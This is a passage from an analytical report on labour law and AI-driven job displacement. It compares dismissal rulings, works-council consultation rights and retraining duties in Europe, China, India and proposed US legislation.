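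The ruling is better known for a passage the judge called a digression. He argued that automating a job merely to cut costs can never justify a dismissal at the lower rate of severance, because this would sacrifice the right to work to the freedom to do business. Jurado Segovia (2020), in *Robotization/automation and objective dismissal for technical reasons*, criticizes this reading as restrictive because it would allow such dismissals only at companies in difficulty. The criticism is sound, since a 2012 reform had removed the words "necessity" and "difficulties" from the article. The judge acknowledged the reform but relied on a dissenting opinion from a 2006 Supreme Court case.

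Most of the Spanish rulings reviewed by Beltran de Heredia Ruiz (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones (suspensivas y extintivas) de la plantilla* went the other way. In 2009 courts upheld the dismissal of a welder whose work robots had taken over, and in 2015 they upheld a dismissal after a firm brought in accounting software. In 2019 a Madrid court ruled against an employer that had replaced three machines with two faster ones and dismissed nine workers, because the employer had not shown that it needed nine fewer people. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz concludes that judges have applied the ordinary rules to automation and that only parliament could introduce a stricter test.

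AI can also eliminate a job when the employer's clients use it. In September 2025 the high court in Valladolid upheld a dismissal at a translation firm whose clients had started to translate texts with AI. The worker had been there since 2007, and the firm had falling sales and had made losses in 2023 and early 2024, according to L&E Global's *Spain* (2026). Training the worker to use AI would not have brought those clients back.

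The Rome case that Italian lawyers have debated most also involved a firm in trouble. A cybersecurity company dismissed a junior graphic designer in May 2023, after a little over a year. Its marketing manager testified that, as the company shrank, he had increasingly done her work himself with AI tools because they were quick and saved money. The Tribunale di Roma (2025) upheld the dismissal. The company had shown that it was in financial crisis, facing eviction for unpaid rent, and that it was cutting design to concentrate on its main products. AI was therefore only part of the reason she lost her job.

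On redeployment, the tribunal found that every suitable post was filled and that the remaining business needed software developers and cyber-intelligence analysts, fields in which the designer had no experience. It compared the jobs with the skills she already had and did not discuss whether she could have been trained for them. Presutto (2026), in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente*, accepts the ruling as an ordinary application of settled principles but thinks the duty to redeploy is no longer enough, and proposes a duty to retrain workers. Such a duty might help the bookkeeper with her eight-week course, but it would probably not have helped this designer, because few companies facing eviction can pay to turn a designer into a software developer.

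A July 2026 ruling from Bilbao shows an employer using AI as a pretext. GHI, which makes industrial furnaces, dismissed a draughtsman in October 2025. In the dismissal letter, the company wrote that new software and AI tools did his work in half the time, and compared the €4,725 annual cost of three licences with his salary of €29,871. According to the Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao's *Sentencia 252/2026* (2026), one colleague had been trained on the software but had never worked with it. The company's report on its use of AI was dated seven months after the dismissal. An internal document from August 2025 showed that the company wanted to get rid of the workers concerned because of their "characteristics and attitudes".

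The judge declared the dismissal unjustified. The company could take him back or pay €12,331 in all, of which he had already received €6,453. The remaining €5,878 is less than two and a half months of his salary. If the tools had saved the €25,000 a year claimed in the letter, the company would have recovered the €5,878 in under three months. The decision was open to appeal.

### More lawsuits than skills?

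Employers object that a duty to retrain produces litigation instead of skills, and these cases give them some support. None of the three workers got training from their lawsuit. The Roman designer waited more than two years for a judgment and had found another design job long before it came. In Bilbao, on the day of the dismissal, the company offered to concede that it was unjustified and pay the draughtsman €4,194, apparently on top of his severance. After eight months in court, he was due about €1,700 more than the company had offered. Fernández Ramírez, who favours stronger protection, also thinks the Spanish training rule has limited effects.

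But these disputes would have arisen even without a duty to retrain. The Spanish cases depended on whether the software was really doing the worker's job, a question courts would face under any law that requires a valid reason for dismissal. In Rome, the duty to redeploy did give the designer another argument, and the company answered it with evidence that its posts were filled.

The objection is stronger against vague rules. The 1991 German ruling doesn't specify how long or expensive a course an employer must offer, and a Spanish employer cannot know in advance how much time a judge will consider reasonable for a particular worker. Both employers have a reason to keep records of what they offered, and perhaps to buy a cheap course mainly as evidence. The Dutch system is more predictable because it fixes the period and checks the case beforehand, although the employer has to wait for permission.

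Court cases are also a poor measure of what a retraining duty achieves, because they arise only when the two sides fail to agree. If the bookkeeper's firm trains her for credit control on its lawyer's advice, she keeps her job and there is no court case. Rulings therefore cannot show how many workers firms retrained to avoid a legally risky dismissal.

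## What power do European works councils have over AI?

A works council represents the whole workforce and has rights while the firm is still planning, whereas dismissal law protects workers individually and usually after the firm has installed the software. Most of the council's rights are to consultation, so it can delay an AI project or change its details, but the employer still decides. In Germany, councils also have codetermination on a few subjects, including training.

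European Works Councils have much weaker rights than national works councils in Germany and France, whose rights are the strongest. EU law also sets minimum rules on informing and consulting workers in every member state.

### Cross-border decisions

The rules on European Works Councils cover companies with at least 1,000 employees in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, including at least 150 in each of two member states, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. These companies do not automatically have a council, but management has to open negotiations on creating one if 100 employees in at least two countries ask in writing. If management does not hold a first meeting within six months, default rules apply.

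The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) revised the 2009 rules on European works councils. Member states have until 1 January 2028 to write the changes into national law and must apply most of them from 2 January 2029.

A European Works Council can deal only with "transnational" matters. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example is in Frankfurt and belongs to a group with 5,000 employees in Germany, France and Ireland. If the group uses the same AI system to replace call staff in all three countries, the matter is clearly transnational. Under the revised text, it is also transnational if only the 40 Frankfurt workers lose their jobs but the change can reasonably be expected to affect staff elsewhere, for example because a team in Dublin has to take the calls that the system cannot handle. The European Works Council has no say over effects limited to Frankfurt, trivial effects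 or ordinary operational decisions.

On transnational matters, management must inform the council early enough for it to study the likely effects and give an opinion before the decision. If the council gives its opinion within a reasonable time, management must also give it a written response with reasons before deciding. The directive does not set a reasonable time in weeks. It depends on how urgent and complex the matter is, so a company that calls its AI project urgent can press for a quick opinion.

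The council has no veto. Management could read its objections to the call system, answer them in writing and approve the system the next day. Under the default rules, the subjects for consultation include skills and training policies, new working methods and restructuring linked to the digital transition. The council could therefore propose retraining the call staff. The group would have to explain a refusal but would not have to train anyone.

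A 2018 European Commission evaluation found that penalties were often too small to deter companies. The revised directive requires member states to impose dissuasive fines on companies that fail to inform or consult, and to take turnover into account or achieve a similar deterrent in another way. It sets no amount and does not require courts to suspend or undo a decision that a company took without consulting. A group that expects to save millions a year might accept a modest fine in order to move quickly, so the directive's effect will depend on what each country puts into its law.

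### Minimum rules in every member state

Directive 98/59/EC, the EU's law on collective redundancies, comes closest to addressing retraining. In a workplace with at least 300 staff, it applies when the employer plans at least 30 dismissals within 30 days or 20 within 90 days, depending on which method the country has chosen. The insurer's 40 dismissals would meet either threshold, so the company would have to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" on how to avoid or reduce the dismissals and soften their consequences, including through help with redeployment or retraining. It would also have to notify a public authority, and the dismissals could normally take effect only 30 days later.

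EU law already requires employers to discuss retraining seriously in every large layoff, but the talks can end without any retraining.

Directive 2002/14/EC requires employers to inform and consult worker representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, even if no jobs are lost. Each country chooses whether this applies to firms with at least 50 employees or to sites with at least 20. Countries also decide how to enforce it, which is one reason why councils in France can stop a software rollout while those in other countries may struggle to.

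The EU's AI Act adds little on job displacement. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. In employment, these are mainly systems used to hire, promote, dismiss, monitor or assign tasks to people. Software that answers customers' calls would not normally be high-risk, even if it replaced the whole call team. Article 26(7) also only requires employers to inform workers. As Ogletree Deakins' *Nanterre Court Of Justice Issues First Decision About Introduction Of AI* (2025) points out, the Act does not affect stronger consultation rights in other EU and national laws.

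### Germany

The main German law is the Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English. The Act's rights apply only where employees have elected a works council. The table shows what happens when a council and an employer cannot agree. The conciliation committee in the table has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair.

| Subject | Section | If the two sides disagree |
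|---|---|---|
| Plans to use AI in working procedures | 90 | Employer decides |
| Staff training in general | 96 | Committee mediates, then employer decides |
| Technology that can monitor staff | 87(1) no. 6 | Committee decides |
| Training when a change makes workers' skills insufficient | 97(2) | Committee decides |
| Whether and how to restructure | 111 and 112 | Committee mediates, then employer decides |
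| Compensation for a restructuring (social plan) | 112 | Committee decides, above certain thresholds |

Under section 90, the Frankfurt insurer must tell its council about the call system in good time and discuss the effects on staff while it can still change the plan. Section 80(3) lets the council call in an expert. Usually a council has to show that it needs one, but a recent amendment removed that requirement when the council has to assess AI.

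Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council a right of codetermination over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An AI call system would probably record how the remaining staff handle the calls it passes on, so the insurer could not switch it on until the council agreed or the committee ruled.

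This is the closest thing a council has to a veto over AI, but it concerns surveillance. The committee could restrict who sees the recordings or how long the firm keeps them, but it could not order the insurer to keep 40 people on the phones. A council can offer its consent in exchange for promises about jobs, and a later section covers how much bargaining power such delays give councils.

### From the first notice to the social plan

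If the insurer wants to replace the call team, it must also follow the restructuring procedure. Section 111 applies to companies with more than 20 employees planning changes that could seriously harm all or a large part of their staff. The insurer must inform the council fully and in good time, and because it has more than 300 employees, the council can bring in a consultant.

The two sides then negotiate two agreements. The first, called a reconciliation of interests, settles whether, when and how the change will happen. The council might ask the insurer to introduce the system over two years, or to keep a dozen people for difficult cases. If the two sides cannot agree, either can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate and can then go to the conciliation committee. The committee can try to broker this first agreement but cannot impose it, so if the talks fail the insurer may proceed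 as planned. An employer that skips these steps owes compensation to the workers it dismisses.

The committee can, however, impose a social plan. It has to weigh the workers' losses and their chances of finding other work against the burden on the company, and it must not endanger the remaining jobs. It has to exclude from the plan anyone who turns down a reasonable job elsewhere in the company or group. The committee must also consider public schemes for preventing unemployment, which gives it a reason to fund training but does not require it to.

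A social plan mostly provides compensation. The Act sets no formula, but suppose the plan pays half a month's wages for each year of service. A call worker earning $52,000 a year with ten years of service would get about $21,700. That is more than the $17,000 cost of twelve weeks of retraining in the earlier example, but she would leave with no new skills unless she paid for them herself.

The insurer might not owe a social plan. When a restructuring consists only of job cuts, section 112a allows the committee to impose a plan only if the cuts are large enough. In a workplace with more than 500 employees, they must affect at least 10 percent of the staff and no fewer than 60 people, and the insurer is cutting 40 out of 600. But this threshold does not apply if the restructuring also involves entirely new working methods or an important change in organisation. The council would therefore stress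 how much the AI system changes the work, and the insurer would have a reason to describe the restructuring as an ordinary staff cut.

### Can a council force the firm to train?

Section 97(2) is the exception to the rule that councils can only ask for training. It applies if the employer has planned or carried out a measure that changes employees' work and leaves their skills insufficient for their duties. The council then has codetermination over training in the establishment, and the committee decides if the two sides disagree. The English translation refers to the "implementation" of training programmes, but the German word, *Einführung*, means introduction, so the council's right covers whether to offer training as well as how to run it. Because planned measures count, the council can act before the system goes live.

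Suppose the insurer keeps 12 of the 40 to check the AI's answers and handle disputed claims. Their work has changed and they lack the skills for it, so the council can demand a course and the committee, an outside body, can order one. The insurer therefore has an enforceable duty to retrain them.

The other 28 are in a weaker position. The section covers workers whose skills no longer suffice for their duties, and the insurer would argue that people whose jobs it has abolished have no duties left to train for. The council could argue that moving to claims processing is a change in their work, but that argument would be hard to make if the insurer had no vacancies there. The Spanish rule on technical changes has the same gap.

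The council can also help the 28 if the insurer tries to dismiss them. An employer must consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without this consultation is void. The council then has a week to object, and one permitted ground is that the employer could keep the worker after reasonable retraining. If it objects on that ground and the worker sues, the insurer generally has to keep employing her until the final judgment, unless a court releases it from this duty. As with dismissal law generally, the objection has little force unless there is a job for her to move into. If there is one, the insurer may find eight or twelve weeks of training cheaper than a year or more of wages during a lawsuit.

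### France

French works councils have no equivalent of section 97(2), but they have been much more visible in disputes over AI. Under Article L2312-8 of the Labour Code, a company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its council, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing new technology. The company may not implement the project until the consultation ends, and judges have enforced this.

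The first ruling on AI came from the court in Nanterre, near Paris, on 14 February 2025. A company had told its council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. It refused to consult because it thought informing the council was enough. The council sued in June. The company opened a consultation in September, but in November the council went back to court, complaining that staff were already using the tools. The company replied that it was only testing them.

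Everyone who reported to the chief operating officer could use one of the programs, Finovox, and the whole communications department had been trained on another, Synthesia, which generates videos. According to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, by CMS, a law firm that advises employers, the judge concluded from this that the project was a first deployment and no longer a simple experiment. The court suspended the project until the end of the consultation, with a penalty of €1,000 a day per violation for up to 90 days, and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

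The council had asked for a penalty of €50,000 a day, Ogletree Deakins reported. On cost alone, the Nanterre penalty of €1,000 a day would not have stopped a company like the insurer, whose AI system saves more than $5,000 a day in wages. But a company that paid the penalty and carried on would risk a higher one, as well as prosecution, since obstructing a works council is a crime in France.

On 15 July 2025 a court in Créteil, near Paris, ruled against a publisher of trade magazines. The publisher had introduced tools that polished articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts, and had repeatedly refused the works council's requests to negotiate a framework for using AI. The judge found it beyond serious dispute that AI was a new technology and that in the press it was likely to affect working conditions. The court suspended the use of the tools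 until consultation with the council ended, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, but allowed the company's internal working groups on AI to continue.

In September 2025, a Paris judge ordered the broadcaster France Télévisions to suspend the company-wide rollout of a generative AI platform that about 800 employees were already using. But the judge did not require the company to consult its works council again on a new version of its human-resources chatbot, because the council had already been consulted on the original and the technology was the same.

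CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* criticises the second part of that ruling, in which the judge accepted that nobody yet knew exactly how the platform would affect staff but ordered a consultation because of its potential effects. CMS argues that a council should have to identify a foreseeable risk, especially when hundreds of people have already used a tool for months. This is a reasonable complaint about legal certainty, but the employer usually knows much more than the council about what the tool is for, and one purpose of a consultation is to obtain that information.

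The Paris Court of Appeal took the broader view on 21 May 2026, in a case much like the one in Créteil. A specialist media company had regulated its journalists' use of ChatGPT and similar tools through an IT policy, and had put its own editorial assistant on the intranet to transcribe recordings, rephrase texts and suggest headlines. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. It did not matter that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative. The court suspended the tools until the works council consultation was complete.

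Employers have also won. On 10 February 2026 a Paris judge held that a company did not have to consult its council on Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. The trial was voluntary and limited to four months, and the company had not yet decided on a full deployment. Copilot was not aimed at particular tasks or jobs, and the judge dismissed the council's warnings about job losses and more intense work as hypothetical. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* notes that the council had claimed a major change to working conditions and had not relied on the rule about new technology, though CMS doubts that relying on it would have changed the result.

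The rulings are more consistent than they first appear. A company can run a short trial with volunteers without a consultation, but it must consult before whole departments use the tool, even if it calls that a trial. During a real trial, workers' fears of losing their jobs are too speculative to count, and by the time they have evidence, the company may have bought the licences and reorganised the work.

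Each suspension lasted until the consultation ended. French rules normally give a council one month to deliver its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and treat silence after that as a negative opinion. A company that provides proper information can therefore expect a delay of a month or two, but one that withholds it risks a much longer dispute. In Nanterre, the consultation was still open more than four months after it began.

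All of these disputes concerned tools that employees would use in their own jobs, and no judge ordered the company to train anyone. For mass layoffs, French law requires an employer with at least 50 staff that dismisses ten or more within 30 days to draw up a job-protection plan, which the labour authorities have to approve. The plan includes measures for redeployment and can include training. A council's opinion on the software would therefore help the insurer's 40 workers less than the plan the company would have to draw up when dismissing them.

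### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would add to these rules. As of early December 2026 it had not published a proposal. *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026), from Finunions, the Finnish unions' Brussels office, gives 15 December as the expected date. The Commission has consulted unions and employers twice, and the second round closed on 28 September.

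That consultation covered five areas, two of which bear on automation. On AI, the Commission asked about making automated decisions more transparent and protecting staff from excessive monitoring. On the digital and green transitions, it asked about supporting skills and dialogue between employers and workers, so that people are not left behind when companies change. Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, cautions that the Commission may not propose new measures in every area and has not decided whether to write one directive or several.

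The part on AI is mostly about "algorithmic management", meaning software that sets shifts, hands out tasks or rates performance. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that for millions of workers the more immediate issue is what happens to the jobs they keep. It calls for the Act to require employers to suspend harmful systems, and for collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems, because a council that hears about software shortly before it is installed has no real influence. The French cases partly support this, since the councils there got real influence over timing, but only after going to court.

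Any rule on retraining would more likely come from the part on transitions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding legislation and complains that too few companies have training entitlements and redeployment pathways when they restructure. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök presents the case of Swedish employers, who want simpler rules, attention to competitiveness and respect for national labour models. Their point about national labour models is a serious objection, because Swedish unions and employers settle much of this by agreement, and a detailed EU law could conflict with those agreements.

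Unions also differ on what matters most in the Act. When 800 construction, transport, food and hospitality workers rallied outside the Commission on 1 December, their demands were about subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, according to the construction unions' federation EFBWW. Even an ambitious proposal would take years to affect workplaces. The European Parliament called for reform of European Works Councils in February 2023, but companies will not have to follow the new rules until January 2029.

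## What do China and India require when firms replace workers?

Neither China nor India has a general requirement that firms retrain workers before automating their jobs. Chinese courts and arbitration panels have ruled against firms that dismissed people because AI could do their work, and have ordered those firms to pay compensation. In India, some employers that cut jobs must pay into a "re-skilling" fund, which pays the money to the dismissed workers.

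### When Chinese law allows a dismissal

An employer in China needs a legal ground to dismiss someone who does not agree to leave. The Labour Contract Law lists only a few (China Justice Observer, *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)*, 2012). In the best-known AI cases, firms relied on Article 40(3), which applies when a contract becomes impossible to perform because of a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind it.

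An article on Mondaq sets out two tests for this. The change has to be of the right kind, and the firm must have tried to agree new contract terms with the worker. If both are met, the firm can dismiss the worker, but it must give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, and in either case severance of one month's wages per year of service. If a court finds the dismissal unlawful, the severance doubles. The worker can ask for the job back instead, unless the contract can no longer be performed.

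The law doesn't define "major change". According to CBL Translations, which publishes guidance on Chinese employment law, the labour ministry's examples include relocation, restructuring and changes of business model, and courts have wide discretion. An employer could reasonably have thought that switching to AI also counted.

As in Spain, China's dismissal rules mention training only for workers who cannot do their jobs, not for those whose jobs disappear. A firm may dismiss an unqualified worker who is still unqualified after training or a transfer. The older Labour Law sets the same condition, as translated in China Daily's *Labour Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015).

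Article 41 has separate rules for mass layoffs, meaning cuts of at least 20 people or 10 percent of a firm's staff. One permitted reason is "major technological innovation", provided the firm still needs the cuts after changing workers' contracts. The firm must explain its situation to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, hear their views and report its plan to the labour authorities. If the insurer with 40 call workers were Chinese, it could try this route to dismiss the whole team, but not to dismiss only one of them.

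### The map collector and the quality checker

A Beijing technology company hired a man surnamed Liu in July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 it began using AI to collect the data automatically and abolished his department, and late that year it dismissed him under Article 40(3). An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and two courts agreed, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten model cases of the year.

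Under Beijing's guidelines, a major change is one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, such as a natural disaster or a policy change that forces a firm to relocate. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI in order to compete, that new technology is a normal business risk a firm should expect, and that dismissing Liu had shifted that risk onto him. The company also failed to prove that it had tried to negotiate new terms with him, so it would probably have lost even if the panel had accepted that adopting AI was a major change.

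Qi Bin, a Shanghai lawyer, told Zhang (2025), in *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal*, that AI had changed jobs in ways neither employers nor employees could have predicted when they signed their contracts. This is a fair point about a contract from 2009, but the company still chose when to adopt the technology and what to do with Liu afterwards.

The company had to pay Liu double the statutory severance. *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*, on the little-known website LeoDex, puts the amount at 791,815 yuan. For fifteen and a half years' service, that would mean a salary of about 25,500 yuan a month. That payment is plausible, but the more detailed accounts of the case do not give an amount.

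The second case is from Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry. A worker surnamed Zhou joined a technology company there in November 2022 to check the answers of AI language models, for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). Once the models could do the checking, the company offered him a lower-ranked job at 15,000 yuan, a 40 percent pay cut. He refused, and it dismissed him in January 2025. Zhou won at arbitration and in the district court, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the result in a ruling it published on 28 April 2026.

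The intermediate court found that the company had not cited "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties", as translated in Pak's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). The company also had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. According to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, the court also ruled that a post with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

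The company had to pay Zhou 261,695 yuan, according to *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (新闻日日睇, 2026), a Chinese news account. That is about ten and a half months of his old salary. EHangzhou reports that the company offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him. If both figures are right and cover the same things, Zhou won less than he had turned down, which is hard to reconcile with reports that he went to arbitration for more money and won.

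### Did the courts require retraining?

The Beijing and Hangzhou rulings did not require the companies to train anyone. They held that adopting AI was not a major change and that neither company had properly offered its worker an alternative. As general advice, the Beijing panel added that employers should first consider new contract terms, training or redeployment. The Hangzhou court gave similar guidance, according to a commentary by the state broadcaster CCTV quoted in Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*.

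News coverage has blurred this distinction. A short summary attached to Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) says firms "must retrain or reasonably reassign workers", while a longer summary on the same page more accurately calls retraining a suggestion.

A Guangzhou ruling published in June 2026 comes closer to a duty to retrain. A technology company had abolished the job of a graphic designer surnamed Wei, saying AI could do his work, and created a broader design job. In *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), published by China National Radio's website 央广网, Judge Chen Shiyuan explained why the dismissal was unlawful. She said courts cannot treat all AI replacement alike and must ask whether it was irresistible and unforeseeable for the particular industry and job. They should also ask whether the old work has gone for good and whether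 training or a transfer could have saved the contract.

Wei's employer could not prove that it had offered him training or the new design job. It had paid him about 41,000 yuan when it dismissed him, and the court ordered it to pay about 35,000 more, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

A firm that trained its designer and still had no work for him might win under Chen's reasoning. It would probably lose under the Beijing panel's, because a firm that chooses to adopt AI cannot call the result a major change. Chinese employers therefore have good reason to offer training but cannot be sure it will protect them in court.

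The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes the three rulings as making employers responsible for keeping displaced workers on the payroll. But the rulings awarded all three workers money and reinstated none of them. If the insurer were in China and unlawfully dismissed a call worker who earned $52,000 a year and had ten years' service, it would owe her about $43,000 more than for a lawful dismissal. Retraining her for $17,000 would cost less, if the insurer had a vacancy. For a worker with one year's service, the extra cost of unlawful dismissal would be only about $4,300. The rulings thus give long-serving workers much more protection than recent hires.

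### The October 2026 guidelines

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese government published guidelines on AI and employment, dated 16 October, from the General Office of the State Council (国务院办公厅, 2026) to provincial governments and ministries. The guidelines contain 18 tasks, and the table shows the ones that matter most for displaced workers.

| Task | Measure | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "Unemployment buffer period", advance notice and help with changing jobs | Firms, which the government "encourages" to try this |
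| 7 | Job-risk assessment of AI projects that could cost many jobs | Officials reviewing the projects |
| 12 | Career advice, training, job referrals and unemployment benefits | Public employment services and the insurance system |
| 13 | Protection of pay, rest and safety | Firms, under existing law, with officials pressing them to comply |
| 18 | Emergency plans for large-scale unemployment | Officials |

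The guidelines put no new legal duty on firms. Task 6 comes closest to a duty to retrain, but a firm that gives workers no warning or help breaks no rule. *人工智能就业风险审查* (互联网法律评论, 2026) points out that the document sets no penalties and does not define what counts as a large impact on jobs.

The buffer period is meant to give workers time to find or train for other work before their jobs end. The Beijing News analysis *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) notes that the guidelines don't set its length or the pay workers would receive. In Guangdong, a subtitle translator surnamed Guo got one month by negotiating with her employer after it gave all her work to AI. A firm could call such a month a buffer period without offering the worker a course or another job.

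Task 7 is more specific. In fields where the state controls market access, officials reviewing an AI project that could eliminate many jobs must assess the risk to employment at the same time, and government departments must arrange support for the workers. In other fields, officials are to assess the risk as circumstances require. The guidelines do not list the fields where assessment is mandatory, so it is unclear whether an insurer that bought a call system would face an assessment.

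Assessments could work as they do in Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province that had assessed 13 major projects by November 2025, before the guidelines existed. The developer submits its own estimate of the effects on jobs, and labour officials then check it, with outside experts if necessary. Assessments like these could become a real condition of approval if the government writes detailed rules.

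The guidelines are also vague about who pays. Workers who lose their jobs can use public services and, if insured, draw unemployment benefits. But the guidelines come with no budget, and *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) lists the funding of buffer periods, retraining and income support as unspecified. A firm that pays wages during a buffer period does so voluntarily or because the worker's contract is still running.

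### Rapid adoption and weak enforcement

The guidelines ask for caution in labour-intensive industries, but the government is also pushing firms to adopt AI quickly. In August 2025 the State Council (国务院, 2025) called for uptake of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines contain no comparable target for retraining.

The share of industrial firms using large models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, according to *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”*, a Zhejiang Daily investigation by 张, 沈 and colleagues (2026). Their interviews suggest that the rulings have not stopped firms from cutting staff. A data developer at a Shanghai securities company told them that his department would lose half its staff this year because AI had largely mastered the work.

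Nobody knows how many firms retrain workers before replacing them. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told the US broadcaster NPR that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, 62 percent more than the year before, but that total covers disputes of every kind. The published AI cases involve only workers willing to spend a year or more in litigation, and firms can avoid such cases by giving another reason for a dismissal.

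Some large firms do retrain workers. The online retailer JD.com says it has moved thousands of customer-service staff into new jobs created by AI, including one who now trains chatbots. It also plans to retrain 700,000 blue-collar workers, but according to 互联网法律评论, the company expects robot maintenance to provide only about 10,000 jobs. The other 690,000 will need different work.

### India's re-skilling fund

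India's rule is much more precise than China's guidelines, but it requires no training. On 8 May 2026 the central government set up a Worker Re-skilling Fund under section 83 of the Industrial Relations Code, a 2020 law. According to Taxmann's *Govt. Establishes Worker Re-skilling Fund Under IR Code* (2026), the fund is meant to support the re-skilling and rehabilitation of retrenched workers, the Indian legal term for workers dismissed through no fault of their own.

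According to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that analyses legislation, an employer must pay 15 days of a worker's last wages into a government account within ten days of retrenching her. The government then transfers the money to her within 45 days. These rules apply only to employers under central government jurisdiction, such as railways, banks, mines and central public companies. State governments are responsible for other employers.

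Despite its name, the fund works like extra severance. The payment depends on the worker's wage, not on the price of a course or the skills she lacks. She doesn't have to enrol in anything, and the employer doesn't have to offer her training or another job. The Code already entitles her to severance of 15 days' pay for each year of service, so the fund adds the equivalent of one more year's severance. The government passes the employer's whole contribution on to her, leaving none of it to pay for courses. The Code also allows the fund to receive money from other sources, so the government could add money for training.

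Like any severance, the payment leaves the worker free to look for a job at once. She doesn't have to prove that a machine replaced her, because every retrenched worker qualifies. But 15 days' wages would not support her through even a short course.

Factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers face a much stronger restriction. They need the government's permission to retrench anyone and must apply 60 days in advance. An official could use that power to press a firm to retrain its workers, but the rules PRS describes don't make training a condition of permission. The fund is only seven months old, so it is too early to tell whether employers pay on time.

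## What have American lawmakers proposed and passed?

American employers can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason, unless a union contract prevents it. The United States therefore lacks the kind of general dismissal law that a rule on automation could build on in Germany or China. Nearly all the American bills instead build on the requirement that employers give notice before a large layoff.

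### The WARN Act

The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time staff to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or operating unit with at least 50 jobs. The threshold for other layoffs is higher, according to *SB 951* (2026), a bill analysis by staff of the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement. A layoff of 50 to 499 people requires notice only if it affects at least a third of the site's full-time staff, while one of 500 or more always requires it. An insurer with 600 employees at one site could therefore dismiss 190 people from various departments without giving notice under the Act.

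The Act requires only that employers give notice to the workers or their union, to local officials and to a state office that offers "rapid response" services, such as help with finding work and information about public courses. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker pay and benefits for the days of notice missed, up to 60, so a firm can skip the notice if it is willing to pay.

Many states have their own versions. California's Cal-WARN Act covers layoffs of 50 or more workers at sites with at least 75 employees, regardless of the share of staff laid off. New York and New Jersey require 90 days' notice, and New Jersey also requires severance of a week's pay for each year of service. These laws give workers more time or money than the federal Act does, but they don't require employers to train them either.

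### Minnesota's duty to retrain

The clearest American proposal for a duty to retrain is Minnesota's Safeguarding Human Intelligence and Employment in Labor Displacement Act, a March 2026 bill numbered SF 4576 in the senate and HF 4369 in the house. It would apply to employers with the equivalent of at least 50 full-time employees in the state.

Under the bill, an employer would have to give 90 days' written notice before AI or other automated technology displaces enough workers to reach a threshold. The notice would go to the workers, their union and the state's commissioner of labor and industry. It would list the functions the employer plans to automate, the number and location of the jobs, the expected date, any retraining offered and the supplier of the AI system.

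During the 90 days after the notice, the employer would have to keep each affected worker in a job or pay equivalent wages, and could dismiss her only for just cause. It would also have to offer her a place, at its own expense, in a retraining programme approved by the commissioner. The approval requirement would stop an employer from offering a worthless course. But the employer could dismiss her on day 91 whether or not she had found other work. The bill also doesn't specify who would pay for the rest of a course that lasts longer than 90 days, or whether she could train during working hours.

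Senators rewrote several provisions of the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026) in committee. As introduced, the bill set a threshold of 25 employees or 25 percent of the employer's workforce, whichever was less, so the insurer could have cut 24 jobs without triggering it. The amended text lowers the threshold to ten employees or 10 percent of the unit or department, which is four people on the insurer's call team of 40 and a single job in a department of ten or fewer. This closes a loophole for firms that automate gradually, but it would also bring many small reorganisations under the law.

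The amended bill also exempts the employer if the displaced worker moves to a position with the same or similar pay and benefits. This gives the insurer a good reason to offer its 15 vacancies to call staff first. However, the exemption covers training as well as notice, so a call worker who moved to claims processing would have no right to training, though the insurer would probably train her anyway because it would need her to do the job. The text doesn't require the new position to be with the same employer. It also refers to "the displaced worker", so it is unclear how the exemption applies when only some of the 40 move.

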